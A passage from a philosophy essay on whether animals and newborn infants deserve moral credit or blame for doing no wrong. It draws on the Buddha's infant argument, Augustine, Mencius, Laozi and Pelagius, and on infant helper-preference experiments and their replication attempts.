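The strongest objections to Rowlands's position now come from philosophers who think he gives animals too little responsibility. Simoneau-Gilbert addresses this question in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among several writers who find the distinction between moral subjects and moral agents hard to maintain.

The encyclopedia discusses Duane, a wild chimpanzee who used to lead females away from the group to dominate them for sex. When a female called Lola repeatedly failed to follow him, he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries. Rowlands can say that Duane had a bad motive but was not to blame. His critics reply that blame is a response to the quality of someone's will, meaning the regard or ill will their conduct expresses. A person can show ill will without thinking about morality.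 If Duane was indifferent to what happened to Lola, he may have shown ill will too, and then resentment would be appropriate. That would not mean anyone should put him on trial, as medieval courts did with farm animals, since we often judge that people have acted badly when we have no right to punish them.

This is close to Talbert's view that blame is anger at a failure to show others the regard they are owed. But it is not clear that Duane owed Lola anything. When we blame someone, we normally demand that he recognise what he did and why it was wrong. If Duane could never understand this, we can be horrified by him and keep other chimpanzees away from him, but it is hard to see what blame would add. Like chimpanzees in general, he could control his impulses to some degree. That makes his case more difficult than Moss's, but it does not mean he understood what he did.

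Praise may require less than blame. Wolf thought so about people, and some defenders of animal responsibility agree that praise is easier to justify. An animal that helps another out of concern may have done something good, whereas a predator that kills usually has no other way to live. If so, we could praise Binti Jua without condemning Duane. However, Wolf still required an ability to act for the right reasons, which brings back the question of whether an animal's concern is enough.

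### Three dogs and a pulled ear

Suppose Moss shares the house with two other dogs, Bruno and Tess, and a toddler pulls each dog's ear. None of them bites.

Moss has no aggressive drive, so he hardly reacts. He is like the harmless creatures Nietzsche laughed at, except that he has teeth. Bruno would like to snap but keeps still, because his owners have trained him by scolding him whenever he snapped. Tess turns to snap, hears the child cry, and licks his hand instead. Let us assume she does so because his distress troubles her.

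| Dog | Korsgaard | Rowlands | Critics who judge quality of will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss, who has no urge to bite | No credit | No credit and no moral motive | No credit, because his calm expresses no regard for the child |
| Bruno, who has learned not to bite | No credit | No credit, and no moral motive if he only fears a scolding | No credit if he only fears a scolding |
| Tess, who stops out of concern | No credit | No credit, but a morally good motive | Some credit |

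Part of the credit for Bruno's restraint belongs to the people who trained him. He resembles the man from the orderly city in Plato's story, who was virtuous only by habit. But Bruno may be the dog with the best claim to some responsibility. Martha Nussbaum thinks we should hold a properly trained dog accountable to some extent for biting a child, because it can reliably follow rules. If she is right, Bruno would be partly to blame if he bit, but he deserves little praise for following the rule, since that is the least we expect of him. Tess has the better motive, even if nobody taught her a rule.

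In practice the three are hard to tell apart. Researchers have seen dogs give friendly attention to others in distress, but a lick can also be a way of avoiding trouble, and the child's cry may simply have startled Tess. The evidence would be better if she also went to him when he cried in another room, where she had nothing to fear or gain.

Real animals also have mixed histories. Binti Jua's keepers had trained her to bring her own infant to them, and some people thought this explained her behaviour. The training may well explain how she handled the boy, but it doesn't show whether she was concerned about him. If she was, Rowlands would say that she acted well for a good reason but still didn't deserve the medal. That seems a little severe, but the boy's parents could be thankful that she was the gorilla who reached him without deciding whether she deserved anything.

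## The newborn infant

A newborn baby has done nothing wrong, but it is too weak to do much harm and has no chance to steal or cheat. It also understands even less than a dog does about why it should not hurt anyone, though most babies will understand one day and a dog probably never will. If doing no wrong were enough to make someone good, newborns would be the best people in the world, because nobody has done less wrong.

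### The carpenter and the wanderer

This argument appears in an ancient Buddhist text, the Majjhima Nikāya, a collection of the Buddha's discourses in Pali. In the 78th discourse, *Muṇḍika the Contemplative*, a carpenter named Pañcakaṅga visits a wandering ascetic named Uggāhamāna. Uggāhamāna tells him that a man has reached the highest attainment if he does no evil with his body, speaks no evil, intends no evil and does not make his living by evil means. Pañcakaṅga neither agrees nor disagrees, and goes to ask the Buddha.

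The Buddha answers with a reduction to absurdity. He takes the claim as true and shows that it leads to a conclusion nobody could accept:

1. Anyone who does no evil in deed, speech, intention or livelihood has reached the highest attainment.
2. A baby boy lying on his back does no evil in any of these ways. He does not even have the idea of a body, so he can hardly do evil with his, and only kicks a little. He has no idea of speech and only cries, no idea of intention and only sulks, and no idea of livelihood beyond his mother's milk.
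3. Therefore the baby has reached the highest attainment.

The conclusion is absurd and the second step seems true, so the first step must be false. This shows only that the four absences are not enough for perfection. The Buddha still thinks a perfect person needs them, since he later includes right speech, right action and right livelihood among that person's qualities.

Uggāhamāna could reply that he meant only people who are able to do evil. That would exclude the baby, but it would still include a man who does no evil because he lives alone on an island with plenty to eat. To exclude that man too, Uggāhamāna would need a condition about why a person does no evil, and none of his four conditions covers that.

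The Buddha then says that anyone who merely has the four absences is on the same level as the baby. This seems harsh on an adult who has spent years learning to control his speech. In *Qualities of a True Recluse*, Anālayo translates a milder version of the discourse that survives in Chinese, where the Buddha grants that such a person is "accomplished in wholesomeness" and denies only that he has reached the highest attainment. Anālayo thinks the Pali version somewhat loses sight of the importance of ethical conduct, which other Pali discourses regularly emphasise.

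The Chinese version has its own difficulty, because the baby also does no evil in the four ways and so would seem to be accomplished in wholesomeness too. Anālayo writes of someone who has *achieved* purity of conduct, which the baby has not. This is probably the best reading, but it again makes the verdict depend on how a person became harmless.

### Understanding and effort

The Buddha requires understanding and training in place of the four absences. A person must know which habits are unskilful, what causes them (a mind affected by passion, aversion or delusion), where they cease and how to practise to end them. He must know the same four things about skilful habits, unskilful intentions and skilful intentions, which makes sixteen points in all.

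The practice consists of four efforts: preventing bad qualities that have not yet arisen, abandoning those that have, developing new good qualities and maintaining existing ones. Someone who completes the training has ten qualities. Eight are the parts of the Buddhist path, from right view to right concentration, and the other two are right knowledge and right release.

A baby and a perfected monk may both go through a day without harming anyone, but only the monk's conduct comes from understanding and effort. Some of this effort doesn't require an occasion to do wrong. Nobody ever tried to bribe Judge Bell, but Bell could still have noticed a growing fondness for money and worked to curb it. If Bell never thought about it, Bell's record on bribery is little more of an achievement than the baby's.

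The Buddha adds that skilful habits must cease as well. In Ñāṇamoli and Bodhi's translation, published on dhamma.gift as *Samaṇamuṇḍikasutta*, the monk remains virtuous but "does not identify with his virtue". A note explains that he no longer thinks of it as "I" or "mine", and that his good conduct no longer generates karma, the force by which actions shape a person's future. He therefore has no interest in taking credit for his conduct, although he has the strongest claim to it.

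### Tendencies that lie dormant

In the *Mahāmālukyasutta* (discourse 64, dhamma.gift), the Buddha denies that a baby has a pure character. He asks his monks whether they remember the five "lower fetters", which tie people to further rebirth: belief in a self, doubt, attachment to rules and observances, sensual desire and ill will. A monk called Mālunkyāputta lists them correctly, but the Buddha criticises him and warns that members of other sects could use the example of a baby to refute him. A baby has no idea of other beings, so he cannot feel ill will towards them. Yet the underlying tendency to ill will "lies within him", as do the tendencies to the other four.

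According to the traditional commentary, Mālunkyāputta thought that the fetters bind people only while actively troubling them. The commentators say that a bad state can be a latent tendency, can rise up and take over the mind, or can lead someone to speak or act badly. On this account, a baby has ill will only as a latent tendency, much as someone can be allergic to peanuts before ever eating one. In a 2013 class listed in *References*, Abhayagiri monastery's index of its teachings, a speaker concluded that there is no childlike purity to get back to.

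The Buddha uses the baby's tendencies to explain why people need training, and he never suggests that the baby is to blame for them. This is more cautious than Zimmerman's view that people are as blameworthy for what they would have done as for what they did.

It is harder to say how anyone could know that the tendencies are there. Nearly all babies grow into people who sometimes feel ill will, but perhaps they acquire it as they grow up. Buddhists can answer that the tendencies come from earlier lives. Someone who doesn't believe in rebirth can say only that babies have the capacity to become cruel, and they can also become kind.

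### The jealous baby

Augustine thought that babies already had real faults, not just tendencies. In the *Confessions*, written around the year 400, he looks for the sins of his own infancy, which he cannot remember, by watching other infants. They cry for things that would hurt them. They are furious when adults, including their parents, do not obey them, and they lash out as hard as they can. Augustine concludes that a baby's innocence lies "in the weakness of the infant's limbs, and not in its will". The Latin text in *Augustine's Confessions, Book I* uses the word *innocens*, which literally means "not harming", so he is saying that the baby's limbs are harmless but its mind is not.

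Augustine's main evidence is a baby he had seen. It was too young to talk, but it turned pale and looked bitterly at another baby who shared its nurse. There was plenty of milk, and the other baby needed it to live. He asks whether anyone could call this innocence.

Augustine may have been right that the baby he saw was jealous. In 2002 the psychologists Sybil Hart and Heather Carrington reported that six-month-olds were more upset when their mothers paid attention to a lifelike doll than to a book, so something like jealousy may well begin early. But Augustine also accuses the baby of begrudging another child the food it needs when there is enough for both. To do that, the baby would have to know that the other child was hungry and that the milk would not run out, and it probably knew only that it wanted the nurse.

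Augustine partly accepts this. He says that what he did as a baby deserved rebuke, but that neither custom nor reason allowed anyone to rebuke him, because he could not have understood. He still considers the faults real, and not small. In his view, adults tolerate them only because children grow out of them, and he points out that nobody would put up with the same behaviour in an older person. But an older person knows better, which could be why the behaviour is a fault in them and not in a baby.

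Augustine's view of babies is consistent with his argument that God does not judge people who die young by what they would have done later. The baby actually feels the rage he describes, even though it can do little to act on it.

### A baby with the strength of a man

The Buddha and Augustine both refuse to give the baby credit for doing no wrong, but for different reasons. The Buddha holds that the baby does not understand enough to do evil, while Augustine holds that it has a bad will and lacks only the strength to act on it, like Thersites, who might have been a tyrant if he had had the power.

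Suppose a baby had the strength of a grown man. Augustine would expect it to attack anyone who kept it waiting for milk, and he would regard the attacks as sins that had been in its will all along. On the Buddha's account, the baby might break its nurse's arm with a kick, but it would be no more capable of an evil action than an ordinary baby.

Thomas Hobbes used both explanations in a preface he added to *De Cive* in 1647. He observed that children cry and even hit their parents when they do not get what they want, but said that they are not wicked, because they cannot do harm and because they lack the use of reason and so have no duties. He thought that a wicked man is almost the same as a child who has grown strong. But Hobbes's second reason seems to account for nearly all of their innocence. A two-year-old who finds a loaded gun can do as much harm as any adult, and if she kills someone,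 nobody thinks that she has become wicked. This supports the Buddha's explanation over Augustine's, because her lack of understanding keeps her from doing wrong even when she is able to hurt people.

### Full virtue, sprouts and neither

Other writers have thought much better of newborns. Chapter 55 of the *Laozi*, the early Chinese classic also called the *Daodejing*, compares a person of abundant virtue to a newborn baby. Wasps do not sting the baby, snakes do not bite it, and wild animals do not seize it. Its bones are soft but its grip is firm, and it can cry all day without becoming hoarse, because it is in perfect harmony.

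This is partly false as a description of babies, since wasps do sting them. The Chinese word for virtue here, *de*, also means something closer to an inner power that comes from living in accordance with the Way, the natural course of things, than to moral goodness. A baby grips and cries with its whole body and without any purpose that could get in the way. Laozi, the book's traditional author, could accept the Buddha's supposedly absurd conclusion in one sense, because he thinks the baby has something most adults have lost. But the advice is for adults, since chapter 28 describes *returning* to the state of an infant, which an infant cannot do. An adult who gives up striving and scheming after years of both has done something the baby has not, and this is close to what Munzer calls mature innocence.

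Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, said that a great person is one who does not lose the heart of a newborn child. The more common reading is that he meant the ruler's own heart, but some commentators think he meant a ruler who keeps the hearts of his people by caring for them as if they were babies. Elsewhere Mencius says that every small child knows how to love its parents. But his famous argument is that any adult who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted to please the parents or win praise. Mencius calls this feeling the sprout of benevolence. He says people also have sprouts of righteousness, propriety and wisdom, as naturally as they have four limbs.

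Mencius says, however, that benevolence must ripen like the five grains, which are the finest of plants but worse than wild grasses if they do not ripen. He can therefore think that babies are naturally inclined towards goodness without thinking that they are already good. His sprouts of virtue correspond to the Buddha's dormant tendencies, and both men conclude that people need a great deal of cultivation.

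Pelagius, a Christian teacher whom Augustine opposed for years, thought that newborns were neither good nor bad. His words survive because Augustine quoted them in order to refute them. Pelagius wrote that people deserve praise or blame only for what they do, not for anything they are born with. They are born with a capacity for good or bad conduct, but "as without virtue, so also without vice". Augustine objected that the Church baptised babies for the forgiveness of sins, which made no sense if they had none, though this is a serious objection only for someone who accepts that practice.

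Pelagius's view is most convincing about credit and blame, because a newborn has done nothing to earn either. It is less convincing about character, because newborns differ in temperament, and some may find it easier than others to become patient or kind. A baby could be lucky in this way without deserving any credit for it.

### Whether babies prefer helpers

Psychologists have tried to find out whether babies can tell good behaviour from bad. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the best-known experiment, which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Babies aged six and ten months watched a puppet with eyes try to climb a steep hill and fail. Then either a helper bumped the climber up the hill or a hinderer bumped it down. After seeing these scenes repeatedly, the babies could reach for either the helper or the hinderer. All 12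 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Other babies chose the helper over a neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer.

In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested that babies may have chosen the helper simply because they like bouncing. In the original videos, the climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill. When it bounced at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that in Scarf's version the climber's eyes did not stay on the top of the hill, so the babies may not have realised where it wanted to go. In her own follow-up, babies preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal.

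Attempts to repeat the original result have often failed. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 babies reached for the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), which Hamlin co-authored, reports a much larger test by ManyBabies, a project in which laboratories around the world run the same experiment. The 37 laboratories tested 1,018 babies and analysed results from 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Among babies who watched the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Among those who instead watched characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

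This is strong evidence against the original finding, at least as a large effect that any competent laboratory could reproduce. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) contrasts it with earlier research suggesting that about two thirds of infants prefer helpers. Testing hundreds of babies would very probably have revealed a preference that large.

The null result from 37 laboratories does not show that babies are indifferent to helping in general. Every laboratory used the same videos, whereas Hamlin and her colleagues had used live puppets in 2007. If the videos failed to interest babies, that would have affected the results in every laboratory. Other displays may work better. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested babies over video calls, using a puppet that loses its ball. One character gives the ball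 back and another takes it away, and the babies looked longer at the one who gave it back. But when a character behaved one way four times and the other way once, the results were mixed, and when the odd act came first, the babies showed no preference. Woo and colleagues think that the evidence as a whole, including the failures, still favours a preference for helpers.

Even if they are right, it is unclear what the babies are evaluating. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) raises the possibility that a baby who sees one character help another learns that the two are close, rather than that the helper is good.

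The experiments are also weaker evidence of babies' goodness than people tend to assume. It makes sense for a creature that needs constant help to prefer helpers, and even a swindler prefers to do business with honest people. The results would support Mencius only if they showed that babies care about the climber, not just that they like the character who helped it. The ManyBabies result doesn't support Augustine either, because choosing at random doesn't show a bad will.

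None of these babies was a newborn, either. The psychologist Marvin Simner reported in 1971 that newborns cry more when they hear another newborn crying than when they hear an equally loud artificial sound. This may be an early form of sympathy, or the babies may just find the sound upsetting. Even Monsó, who thinks that animals can be morally motivated by distress they catch from others, requires that the distress produce an urge to help, and crying newborns show no sign of one.

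### Prizing what nobody has earned

If newborns deserve no credit for their innocence, it may seem odd that people value it so much. Kant wrote in the *Groundwork* that innocence is splendid but hard to protect and easily seduced. He meant ordinary people who know what is right without any philosophy, but argue with their duty as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Plato's soul from the orderly city, which had been good by habit and then chose a tyrant's life, is a fair example. Kant concluded that even people with sound moral judgment need some theory to hold on to it, but he did not conclude that their innocence had been worthless.

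In his essay *Lost Innocence* (1976), the philosopher Herbert Morris connects the loss of innocence with knowledge, as in the story of Adam and Eve, who ate from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. They came to know evil through their own experience of it, not just as a new fact. This suggests that people use "innocence" to mean both freedom from guilt, which is how Müller defined it, and a lack of acquaintance with evil.

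A girl of six who sees soldiers kill her father loses her innocence in the second sense but not in the first. What the soldiers did plainly does not make her deserve less credit than she did the day before, so her earlier innocence cannot have earned her any. Yet she has lost something valuable, and the soldiers wronged her by taking it away, as well as by killing her father. So people can value innocence without giving anyone credit for it, as they do with good eyesight. Nobody deserves praise for being born with good eyesight, but it is worth protecting, and someone who destroys it does a serious wrong.

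The girl's suffering explains most of what is terrible about this case, but her innocence may matter too. Parents sometimes feel slightly sad when a child first understands what a war is, even if a gentle teacher explained it and the child is not particularly upset. They may be sad because she will worry more, but they also seem to value the trust she used to have in other people.

Few people would want the child to keep this trust forever, whatever it is worth. Aristotle remarked that nobody would choose to live a whole life with the mind of a child, however much they enjoyed what children enjoy. An adult who had never understood cruelty would be easy to deceive and bad at protecting others. Innocence therefore seems valuable mainly in childhood, when other people can protect the child. Its value gives them a reason to look after her, but not to praise her. A mother who calls her newborn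 son perfect is not making Uggāhamāna's mistake, because she doesn't suppose that he has attained anything.
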